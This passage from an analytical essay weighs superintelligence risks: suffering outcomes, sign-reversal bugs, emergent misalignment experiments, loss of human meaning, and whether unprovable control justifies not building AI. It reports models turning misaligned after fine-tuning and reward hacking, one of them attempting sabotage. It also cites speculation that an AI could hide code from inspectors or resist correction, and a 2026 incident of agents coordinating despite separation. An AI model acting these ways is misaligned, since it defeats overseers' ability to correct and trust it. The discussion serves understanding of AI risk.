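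This route requires at least two powerful agents, so it doesn't apply if a single AI takes over everything. It doesn't require people to lose control either, since two governments with perfectly obedient AIs could make the same threats. Nuclear states have threatened one another with mass killing for decades without carrying it out. This record is mildly reassuring, but it is short and includes only a few states.

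The researcher Carl Shulman argues that if intense pleasure and intense suffering take the same amount of energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness should lead a civilisation to create more pleasure than suffering. This makes a net suffering outcome less likely, but if somebody carries out a threat, there could still be an astronomical number of victims.

### Cruelty by people in command

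Yampolskiy puts more emphasis on cruel people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked what would happen if a malevolent person used a superintelligence to torture all humans for as long as possible. If AI had cured ageing, the victims might never escape by dying. Three speakers in the interviews Koçak and colleagues collected made a related argument about people who want to do as much harm as they can.

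Such people exist. Besides carrying out the attacks described earlier, Aum Shinrikyo kidnapped and drugged people who tried to leave, and gave some of them electric shocks. Baumann is especially concerned about malevolent people with great power, such as Hitler and Stalin. He also points out that ordinary people can support cruelty when they think the victims deserve it, as the history of criminal punishment shows.

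A well-meant plan could also allow cruelty. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people used theirs for torture, there would be 800,000 such places.

In these cases, the AI does what its owner wants, so they don't help to show that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Yampolskiy's argument about control implies that this risk is limited. A tyrant might need the AI to obey only once to kill everyone, but would need it to obey for ever to torture everyone for ever. If small risks of failure add up, as Yampolskiy argues, the tyrant would eventually lose control too.

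This is limited comfort, because a thousand years of torture would be terrible even if it ended, and a tyrant could build an AI that *wanted* to torture people and needed no further orders. Yampolskiy had such a system in mind when he wrote of AI that is malevolent by design. But to build one, the tyrant would have to give a superintelligence exactly the intended goal, which most researchers fear nobody can yet do reliably.

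### Near misses

An AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this a "near miss". An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not value minds for their own sake, but one that developers have tried to give human values is more likely to create beings like us. A mistake in its values could then make those beings miserable.

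In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, V, but an error reverses the sign, so it maximises −V. Suppose V scores a happy world at 100, an empty world at 0 and a world of torture at −100. After the reversal, the AI ranks the world of torture first and the happy world last. If V were vague, the AI would do less damage because it would have a less accurate description of what people would hate.

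In Tomasik's second example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands how happiness works and creates minds that suffer from severe depression and anxiety. He thinks this is perhaps more realistic than the sign error. He expects it to involve much less intense suffering, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

An AI might also learn a bad value correctly. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to views like these could preserve suffering that people would later want to end. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) similarly warns that an AI that faithfully adopted present values might expand factory farming and make it very hard to abolish.

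Tomasik suggests that the danger of near misses first rises and then falls as alignment improves. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be too far from human values for a near miss, and with perfect alignment there would be no miss. Nobody knows whether further progress from today's level would raise or lower the danger. This complicates Yampolskiy's view that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", since a partly aligned AI might be safer in some ways but more likely to produce a near miss.

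Sotala and Gloor still expect alignment research to reduce suffering risks overall, because nearly everyone's values oppose vast suffering. Tomasik himself doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. An almost aligned AI might at least avoid creating the worst suffering, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate torture if this helped it make paperclips.

### Reversals in real models

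OpenAI accidentally produced a small sign reversal in 2019. Its *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model with 774 million parameters to write text that human raters preferred. The training rewarded text likely to get good ratings and penalized the model for straying too far from natural language.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that made a language model produce "maximally bad" output rather than gibberish. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English but was optimized for the worst ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered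 the problem only after it had finished.

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post, cites this bug as a reason to reconsider its author's earlier view that outcomes worse than death would require some kind of "negative miracle". The bug shows that an error can reverse a system's goal without damaging its abilities. But the model could only write text, and the researchers were able to fix the code and retrain the model. A similar error in a superintelligence would cause vast suffering only if it got past every test and nobody could correct the system afterwards.

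There are also simple precautions. Tomasik mentions having independent teams specify the goal, so that a sign error by one team would show up as a disagreement. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. Reversing such an AI's goal might still be disastrous, but the AI wouldn't have enough information to identify the worst possible world.

A later experiment produced something like a reversal without a bug. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned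 answers to those questions.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the broader misalignment, which did not appear in another version of the experiment where users said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. In the first version, the model seems to have learned something more general, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

Follow-up work found that the effect can arise by accident and that developers can sometimes undo it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that when models learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

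*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a result closer to Tomasik's sign error. Researchers took a reward model, a network that scores answers to train other models, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The reward model's preferences then reversed in seven other subjects. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. Any system trained with a reversed reward model would learn to do what people dislike.

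These experiments are still a long way from suffering on a vast scale. The researchers deliberately used harmful data in two of them. In the main test by Betley and colleagues, about four-fifths of the answers were not misaligned, and writing that AI should enslave humans is very different from having a plan to do it. Still, the results make it less reassuring that current models know a great deal about what people value, because a small amount of training can turn some of that knowledge against people.

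### Indifferent AI and helpful AI

An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them to take their resources or stop them from interfering, for the reasons covered in the previous section, but this might not cause lasting suffering. People need food and sleep and work slowly compared with machines, so a superintelligence would probably find it more efficient to kill them quickly than to keep them alive in misery. For humans, indifference is therefore a better argument for extinction than for a suffering risk. Any vast suffering that followed would mostly affect digital minds or animals.

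A superintelligence with good values could also end a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that it could become a single global authority strong enough to prevent most of the outcomes they describe, including those caused by competition and human cruelty. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also says that AI could substantially reduce suffering or increase it, possibly on an astronomical scale. If people never build a superintelligence, they avoid the new risks but also give up this help.

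It is less clear how much people would give up by not building superintelligence. Sotala and Gloor report that about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste, which suggests that a lack of technology isn't always the problem. Narrow AI, which Yampolskiy would permit, could help treat disease and develop replacements for meat. It couldn't do everything a benevolent superintelligence might, such as relieving the suffering of wild animals across the planet, but it would carry much less risk.

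Baumann admits that his scenarios are informed guesses, and that together they might account for only a small part of the total risk. Scholars in the Middle Ages couldn't have foreseen the atomic bomb, and we may be equally unable to foresee the main causes of future suffering. The warning is sensible, but it also means nobody can estimate the probability of such suffering with much confidence.

### Weighing suffering against extinction

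According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of a suffering risk coming true at at least 0.1 per cent. To illustrate, suppose that the probability is 0.1 per cent and that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Suppose also that a good future would contain 8 trillion happy lives, extinction none, and the suffering outcome 8 trillion miserable ones.

On Sotala and Gloor's simple scale, a happy life counts as +1, no life as 0 and a miserable life as −1. Replacing −1 with −w allows for different views about suffering. Compared with the good future, extinction loses 8 trillion units, an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 trillion, or 800 billion. The suffering outcome loses 8 trillion × (1 + w), an expected loss of 8 billion × (1 + w).

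| Weight of a miserable life (w) | Expected cost of extinction (billions) | Expected cost of the suffering outcome (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 16 |
| 10 | 800 | 88 |
| 99 | 800 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 8,008 |

If one happy life makes up for one miserable life, extinction is 50 times as great a concern as the suffering outcome. The two are equal if it takes 99 happy lives to make up for a miserable one, and the suffering outcome matters more if it takes more than 99. The result depends just as much on the probabilities. If the suffering outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, the two would be equal only if it took 99,999 happy lives to make up for a miserable one.

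The ranking also depends on whether it is bad for happy people never to exist. Some philosophers think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create new happy people. On this view, the only loss from extinction would be the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, so its expected harm would be 0.8 billion. The suffering outcome would have an expected harm of 8 billion × w, which is ten times as much even when w is 1.

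Very high weights lead to conclusions that few people would accept. Suppose survival brings a 99.9 per cent chance of the good future and a 0.1 per cent chance of the suffering outcome. If the weight w is 1,000, the average value per life is 0.999 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about −0.001, so extinction would be slightly better than survival. Someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for torture is in effect using an infinite weight, and would reach the same conclusion however small the chance of torture.

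Rozas calls this the problem of fanaticism and criticises Baumann for overlooking it. He adds that nobody has yet found a good alternative to expected value that avoids it. He suggests concentrating on less extreme but more likely kinds of suffering. This seems wise, since the figures for the most extreme outcomes are mostly guesswork.

The ranking may not matter much to anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because not building it avoids both dangers. It matters more to people who build one anyway and have to choose which failures to guard against. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. One such measure is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the AI's main goal fails a safety check. "Minimise suffering" would be a poor choice, because rivals could exploit it by threatening to create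 more suffering, and the AI could achieve it by killing everyone.

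## How advanced AI could take meaning out of human life

A superintelligence could keep everyone alive, healthy and free of pain but leave them with nothing they thought worth doing. Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher and collaborator of Yampolskiy's, says in Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* that being alive and not suffering isn't enough for people who have no purpose.

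The argument is that people find meaning in being needed, achieving difficult things and shaping their own future, and that a system that did everything better would remove all three. A nurse, for example, matters to her patients because they would be worse off without her. If a machine nursed them better, they would lose nothing when she left. If she turned to medical research, the machine would make every discovery first. If she and her neighbours drew up a plan for their town, the machine would have a better one, and they would look foolish for turning it down.

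The first premise leaves out much, including friendship, religious faith and love of music. The second needs an extra step, because nearly everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do. A village doctor isn't the best in the world, but the best doctor can see perhaps 20 patients a day, so the village still needs its own. People can copy software, however, so the best machine doctor could see every patient in the world at once. Easy copying would therefore do more than superior skill to stop people needing one another's work.

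### What ikigai means

In 2020, Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* named the risk of losing meaning in life "i-risk" and translated the Japanese word ikigai as a "reason or purpose to live". Their later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, distinguishes *ikigai taishō*, the activities and experiences that make someone's life worth living, from *ikigai kan*, the feeling they produce. For a keen gardener, growing tomatoes is *ikigai taishō* and her resulting satisfaction with life is *ikigai kan*. AI threatens the activities and therefore the feeling.

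The activities that give life meaning may involve play, work, learning, teaching or other things worth doing. Ziesche and Yampolskiy worry most about work, and they expect AI that generates text, images and music to extend the loss of meaning from routine jobs to creative ones. A novelist could keep writing as a hobby, but they think she would find it frustrating if AI wrote far better novels in much less time.

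Many people outside Japan know ikigai from a diagram that places it where four circles overlap: what you love, what you are good at, what the world needs and what people will pay you for. The diagram adapts an earlier Western drawing about purpose. In *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI*, Mogi argues that even "purpose in life" is a mistranslation, and that ikigai frees people from the idea that meaning depends on productivity. The Japanese government's description of ikigai includes children, friends and hobbies. Mieko Kamiya, whose 1966 book made the idea popular, was a psychiatrist who treated leprosy patients in a sanatorium, and careers were not her subject.

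The four-circle diagram of ikigai makes the threat from AI look worse than the original Japanese idea does. *The same heaven*, a LessWrong post, argues that two of the circles would disappear even if everyone shared in the wealth AI produced, since the world would no longer need people's work or have good reason to pay for it. If ikigai required all four circles, nobody could then have it. But that requirement is too strict, because it would mean that a retired woman who loves her garden and her grandchildren has no ikigai today.

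Ziesche and Yampolskiy also discuss the Ikigai-9, a Japanese questionnaire that measures the feeling of ikigai through nine statements. Three are about mattering to others, for instance "I feel that I am contributing to someone or to society". The other six are about things like happiness, curiosity and wanting to learn. Suppose a man rates every statement 5 out of 5, and AI then reduces his ratings for the three social statements to 1. His total falls from 45 to 33, which is a serious loss, but he keeps most of his score. This calculation may understate the loss, because a man who feels useless may soon stop wanting to learn anything.

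### Losing control and losing purpose

People's lives could lose meaning if they no longer decided anything important. A hostile superintelligence might take these decisions from them, or they might hand them over bit by bit, as in the gradual disempowerment described earlier. Nyholm and Rüther imagine a gentler version, in which software makes or recommends most of the laborious choices in daily life. Someone whose software chose her job, home and friends might live pleasantly but could hardly say that she had shaped her life.

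People could also lose meaning even if AI remained safe and obedient. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists the loss of human agency separately from the devaluation of human effort. Suppose a surgeon loses three patients in every 100 and a machine loses one. Nobody orders her to stop, but if she keeps operating, two more people in every 100 will die so that she can feel useful, and a decent surgeon would find little meaning in that. Being able to switch the machine off doesn't help her, because more patients would die if she did.

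If people control advanced AI, they can try to preserve meaning by ordering it to leave certain activities alone, much as chess federations forbid players to consult a computer during a game. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the question of whether meaning that people preserve artificially could satisfy them. The answer probably depends on how much harm the restriction does. Human surgeons would know that a ban on machine surgeons was killing patients, while keeping machine actors out of the school play would harm nobody.

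### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, keep control of it and use it well, then considers what would be left for them to do.

In shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work for a living because machines do their jobs better. According to the writer Calum Chace's summary of Bostrom's book, a few jobs might survive where customers want a conscious person to do them, but conscious machines could take those too. People could still live meaningful lives by creating things, having fun and doing unpaid work they enjoy. Bostrom considers this the easier problem.

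In deep redundancy, people have no need for effort, and many leisure activities also lose their point. A man who jogs to stay fit could let tiny machines in his body keep him fitter. If he browses antique shops for a chair he will like, an AI that knows his taste could immediately find him a better one. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs to do anything as a means to a practical end. The problem extends well beyond unemployment, since many hobbies are at least partly a means to something.

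Bostrom applies the reasoning even to parenting. The Independent quotes him as saying that parents might slightly harm their child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves. This would be true if a good childhood consisted only of results such as health and knowledge, which a machine might deliver more reliably. But a girl who wants her father to read to her wants him in particular, even if a machine would read better.

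Deep redundancy, in which a superintelligence makes human effort unnecessary, extends only to aims that don't specify who acts. A superintelligence can provide a gardener with tomatoes, but however capable it is, it can't fulfil for her the wish to have grown them herself. Bostrom includes aims like this in his "five rings of defence" against futility, which are pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and ties to other people and their culture. Examples of such aims include climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do, and making a present by hand for someone you love.

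It is harder to judge whether such aims could fill a whole life. Chace notes that if technology made lives very long, parenting would occupy only a small part of them. The same may be true of most things people do for one another.

### The achievement gap

Work can lose meaning long before it disappears. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that people may keep their jobs and still be unable to take credit for what the workplace produces. They assess an achievement by four things:

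- the value of the result;
- how far the person caused it, as opposed to being lucky;
- what it cost her in effort, time or training;
- whether she did it voluntarily.

Suppose a buyer at the coffee company used to taste hundreds of samples each season and choose the beans. Now an AI chooses them, and she drives to the farms on its list to collect them. The coffee may be better than ever, but she is no longer the reason it is good, her palate no longer matters, and driving is a less valuable contribution than choosing. She still does her work as voluntarily as before.

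A person would keep more of the credit if she drew up the plan and the machines carried it out. Danaher and Nyholm expect these planning jobs to go mainly to a small elite. They also think that even people in charge lose credit when a system finds its own methods. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo made moves that surprised its programmers, who therefore couldn't claim credit for them.

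AlphaGo's programmers could claim the program itself as their achievement, and it was surely a greater one than a good move in Go. Automation can open up harder tasks while it closes off old ones, so a loss of achievement in one job doesn't show that people achieve less overall. Danaher and Nyholm argue convincingly that warehouse workers achieve less when they follow a route that an algorithm has planned. Extending that argument to everyone assumes that no harder task remains for people to move on to. That assumption is reasonable for a superintelligence but not for current AI.

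Some writers suggest that employers could make up for lost achievement by offering more autonomy, better training and a stronger sense of community. But they acknowledge that friendly colleagues may not be much comfort to someone whose only task is to staple paper.

### Rival accounts of a meaningful life

How much people would lose depends on what makes a life meaningful, which philosophers disagree about. On one account, a life has meaning if it satisfies the desires of the person living it. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever took pity on him and gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. On this account, that desire would make his life meaningful.

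If so, superintelligence threatens only people with certain desires. A researcher who wants malaria to end will be delighted if an AI ends it, but one who wants to end it herself will be disappointed. Similarly, in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, Yampolskiy thinks people who love their work, as he does, would have to find another source of meaning, while those who do boring jobs only to survive would find automation liberating. In Bostrom's scenario, people can also alter human nature, so they could remove the desire to be useful. This would solve the problem in theory, but the same method could make people content with almost anything, including rolling stones.

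The philosopher Susan Wolf rejects the idea that satisfaction is enough for a meaningful life. In her account, which Scripter (2026) quotes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, a person must be attracted to something that deserves it and must also be "able to do something about it or with it". Sisyphus fails this test even if he enjoys his task, because the task is worthless. The surgeon loves medicine, which is worth loving, but she can no longer do anything about her patients' health that the machine wouldn't do better. Someone who spends years learning to appreciate Bach is much safer, because she was never improving his music and no machine can appreciate it for her.

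If meaning comes from achievement, people have more to lose, because AI could produce nearly every valuable result without them. But Danaher and Nyholm also count some achievements whose results are neither good nor bad for the world, such as Lee Sedol's 18 world titles at Go. They consider his victories praiseworthy for the excellence he displayed. People could go on achieving things of this kind alongside a superintelligence.

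Machines that outperform people threaten relationships less than other sources of meaning, because people don't usually choose their friends for being the best at anything. Relationships are more vulnerable to neglect. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) describes care as a set of skills that people have to cultivate and that make life worth living. Rousse interprets the "human enfeeblement" Russell has warned of as an erosion of the ability to care, not only a loss of knowledge. For example, a father might let a machine soothe his crying son, choose his wife's birthday present and keep his mother company. He would still have a family, but he would get less practice at caring for them. This could happen well before superintelligence, but it is avoidable. Rousse wants designers to build AI that supports people's capacity to care.

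The argument that advanced AI could take meaning out of life is strong for people who find meaning mainly in being useful, and much weaker for those who find it in friendship, music or play. Most people presumably depend on some mixture of these, and not everyone can choose to change it.

### Difficulty people choose

The philosopher Bernard Suits answered part of the argument in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could easily carry her ball to the hole, but she hits it with a club because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits then described a utopia in which people can have anything they want without effort, and he concluded that they would play games. A man who enjoyed carpentry would be playing a game if he built a house even though he could have had one without building it.

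John Danaher, a co-author of the achievement-gap paper, defended a future of this sort in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). People already behave in many ways that support his view. They still run marathons, although cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and they still climb Everest, although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005.

Danaher and Nyholm's own account seems to pose a problem here, because they hold that making a task arbitrarily harder earns no extra praise. A builder who ties one hand behind his back deserves no more credit for the house. But whether a difficulty is arbitrary depends on the aim. The handicap is pointless if the builder wants a house, but necessary if he wants to find out whether he can build one with a single hand.

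But games are a poor substitute for being needed. A goalkeeper's team needs her only because 11 people agreed to play football. Someone who finds meaning in feeding her children or curing the sick wants to meet a need that nobody invented to give her something to do. Suits had doubts too. His character the Grasshopper fears that people in utopia might decide their lives weren't worth living if they discovered that they were only playing games.

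Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that AI should restore people's sense of being needed by building virtual worlds for each person. In these worlds, doctors could treat simulated patients, teachers could teach simulated pupils and scientists could study the physics of an invented universe. Computer-controlled characters would give each person just as much praise and gratitude as that person craved. Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that this differs from stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, since people would still have to do the activities.

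The plan fails people who want to be needed. If a doctor's simulated patients feel nothing, she isn't helping anyone and is wrong to believe that they need her. If they do feel something, somebody has created beings who suffer from illnesses so that she can enjoy curing them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recognise that conscious characters would have moral claims and that people mustn't harm them, but that restriction rules out many simulated medical careers. The plan works better for learning and exploration, which don't require anyone else to be in need.

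Yampolskiy thinks the control problem has no solution, but the paper he wrote with Ziesche is hopeful about the problem of lost meaning. Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that an advanced AI with the wrong values might not help people find their ikigai, or reason for living, and might even stop them from pursuing it. Their remedy would therefore need a well-behaved AI, which Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee.

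### Go and chess after machines won

Lee lost to AlphaGo four games to one. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told reporters that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one player. This is the reaction the argument predicts. But Lee's ambition was unusual. Only one person at a time can be the best Go player in the world, so nearly everyone who has enjoyed the game has done so without being the best.

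In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how each of 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 changed the player's chances of winning. After superhuman programs arrived, the quality of human play improved significantly, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. Players apparently learned from the programs. However, the figures for recent years leave out anyone who gave up, as Lee did, and move quality doesn't measure whether players found the game worthwhile.

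Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, but people still play the game. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the website Chess.com reached 100 million members in December 2022. That figure counts accounts, not active players, and the COVID-19 pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* had recently drawn people to the game. Even so, the popularity of chess suggests that an activity doesn't become pointless just because machines are better at it.

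People don't play chess because others need them to, so they kept their reasons for playing after computers became better at it. Farmers, nurses and engineers do have the reason that others need their work. The history of games is a poor guide to how they would feel if AI took that reason away.

### Unemployment and retirement

Unemployment provides more direct evidence of what happens to people when nobody wants their work. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly every family had lost its income when the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library. They didn't naturally turn to other sources of meaning, even ones close at hand.

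Scripter discusses similar findings from the United States. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton traced a rise in "deaths of despair" to the decline of working-class life. They blamed the loss of money less than the loss of meaning, dignity and community that followed when jobs disappeared.

Some philosophers and economists reply that people could find meaning outside work. Danaher goes further and argues that paid work is bad for most people, so they would do better without it. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks work matters so much to us mainly because we spend most of our lives doing it. If people spent their days on something else, they might find meaning in that.

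A study of retirement supports Susskind's view. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose substantially, although they had no job before or after. The economists suggest this is because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work. If they are right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, and nobody would fail to meet it in a society where nobody worked.

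Scripter accepts that the harm might not occur in a society where nobody had worked for a long time. He is concerned about the years before that, when some people have lost their jobs and most of their neighbours haven't. He also argues that people build up meaning over a lifetime and can't simply exchange one source for another. A woman who has translated novels for 30 years has skills, friendships and a sense of herself that grew out of translating. A pottery class might be just as worthwhile in the abstract, but it wouldn't replace them. Her grandchildren might never feel the loss, because they would have grown up with other things to care about.

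This makes the harm more certain in the short term but less certain in the long term. It also complicates Yampolskiy's argument that the risk to meaning is a reason never to build superintelligence, since a slower transition would spare people some of the shock. But it would not prevent deep redundancy, which would last as long as the machines did.

### Motivation after working with AI

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, reports four online experiments on how AI affects people's interest in their own work. The 3,562 participants did a task such as drafting an email or coming up with ideas, either with an AI system or alone, and then did a different task. AI improved their work on the first task, but people who then worked alone after using it reported less interest in the task for its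 own sake and more boredom. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers wrote that motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent. These people also felt more in control once they were working alone, but this didn't restore their interest.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help from an AI, people working without it did worse and were more likely to give up than those who had received no help.

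These results are a problem for the reply from games, which assumes that people will keep choosing difficulty when they no longer have to. If people lose patience with hard tasks after ten minutes of assistance, a lifetime of it might leave them with little interest in Go. But both sets of experiments were short, and the participants had no particular reason to care about the tasks. A climber who has dreamed of Everest since childhood may be harder to discourage than someone writing a practice email for a small payment.

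### A condition nobody has lived in

None of this evidence comes from people whose effort had become entirely unnecessary. A Go professional who can't beat a machine still has pupils to teach and perhaps a family to support. Unemployed people lose income and respect as well as work, so redundancy alone may cause less unhappiness than they report. Pensioners can look back on a career, and many still look after grandchildren or sick relatives, so redundancy may be harder than their contentment suggests. Participants in an online experiment return afterwards to a world where many things can still be done only by people.

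Aristocrats with servants came closer to not being needed, since they didn't have to work. But they had estates to manage and rivals to impress, and other people's lives depended on their decisions. Researchers can't easily create a situation in which people aren't needed either. They could pay volunteers to live for a year in a house where machines did everything, but the volunteers would know that people outside still needed them and that they could go home when the year ended.

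## From "control cannot be guaranteed" to "it should not be built"

Yampolskiy argues that nobody should build a superintelligence, because nobody can guarantee control over it and a failure could be permanent and total. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because people build many things they can't prove safe. Whether superintelligence should be an exception depends mostly on how the risk changes over time and whether people could recover from a failure.

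### How a small risk adds up

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would have to stay safe for ever, so any constant chance of failure above zero eventually leads to failure. If the chance of a catastrophic failure is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of a century without a catastrophic failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

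| Chance of failure each year | Chance of a safe century | Chance of 1,000 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A lower p buys time, but the chance of lasting for ever is zero in every row.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. In ordinary computer security, defenders try to reduce the number of successful attacks. With a superintelligence, they would have to prevent every attack from succeeding, because a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. The paper calls this goal unachievable. Yampolskiy made the point more generally in 2020, writing that every security system eventually fails and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer".

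No experience could count against that thesis, because a system with a perfect record can always be described as one that hasn't failed yet. The thesis also doesn't specify when failure will happen, so it is consistent with a lock that holds for an afternoon and with one that holds for 10,000 years.

### When the risk changes

The result is very different if the yearly risk falls. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, like the risk of each rewrite in an earlier example, the total stays just below 2 per cent. More generally, if the first year's risk is p and each later year's risk is r times the last, the risks add up to p/(1 − r). *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (Oman Observer, 2022), a column by the political scientist Joseph Nye, gives an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and people cut it by a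 fifth each year, the total for all time is 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. Nye thought people could "live moral lives with that probability".

A falling risk avoids eventual failure only if it falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so failure is certain in the end. But the chance of failure in the first century is only about 5 per cent, and it would take roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50 per cent. Yampolskiy would be right that such a system couldn't stay safe for ever, but this wouldn't matter in practice.

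The annual risk could also rise. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by a tenth each year as the AI becomes more capable, the chance of getting through 50 years is about 30 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the risk stays constant.

Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he agreed that defenders could keep up for a while, but said the gap in intelligence would eventually be too large and that attackers need to find only one weakness. He also argued that a self-modifying AI could store parts of its code elsewhere, where inspectors might never look.

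However, one argument that a superintelligence would resist correction also suggests that the risk could fall even as the AI becomes more capable. An agent that protects its goals would protect good goals as firmly as bad ones. If the first superintelligence wanted what people want, most of the danger would lie in building it, and the yearly risk might drop steeply afterwards. People would then be safe without being in control, so this wouldn't meet Yampolskiy's definition of a solution.

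The formula also assumes that each year is like a separate roll of a die. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI's design is sound and will never fail, and a 10 per cent chance that it is flawed and has a 10 per cent risk of failing each year. The risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the chance of *ever* failing is 10 per cent instead of 100. Each safe year is evidence that the design is sound, and after 30 of them the chance that it is flawed is only about 0.5 per cent. People come to trust a new bridge in a similar way. This kind of evidence is much weaker for an agent that might behave well only until people can no longer correct it, because a flawed design could also produce 30 safe years.

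### Whether people could recover

The p in the formula should count only failures that people can't reverse. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, but only one such failure in 1,000 is irreversible, the yearly risk of permanent catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a century without one is 99 per cent.

LeCun expects most failures to be repairable. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he described technology as a game of cat and mouse in which people develop countermeasures to each new threat. He said that if an AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would be at least as intelligent and would block the attempt like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive advantage for long.

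AI systems could plausibly check one another when attackers and defenders are about equally strong and the defenders stay loyal, but people can't assume this will always happen. If one company trained both the attacker and the defender, they might have the same faults. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, hundreds of agents took part together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Yampolskiy replies that damage grows with capability. People recover when existing systems fail because those systems can do only limited harm, but a system able to affect all of humanity could do harm on that scale. People have recovered from every incident so far, but both LeCun and Yampolskiy would expect that with systems this weak, so the record doesn't settle which of them is right about stronger ones.

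### Living without proof

People fly in airliners and live near nuclear reactors, though nobody has proved that either will never fail. The US reactor standard mentioned earlier requires the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. If 400 reactors each ran at that limit, the chance that none would suffer core damage in a century would be 0.9999 to the power 40,000, or about 2 per cent. Anyone who accepts that standard for a large number of reactors accepts that at least one will almost certainly fail at some point.

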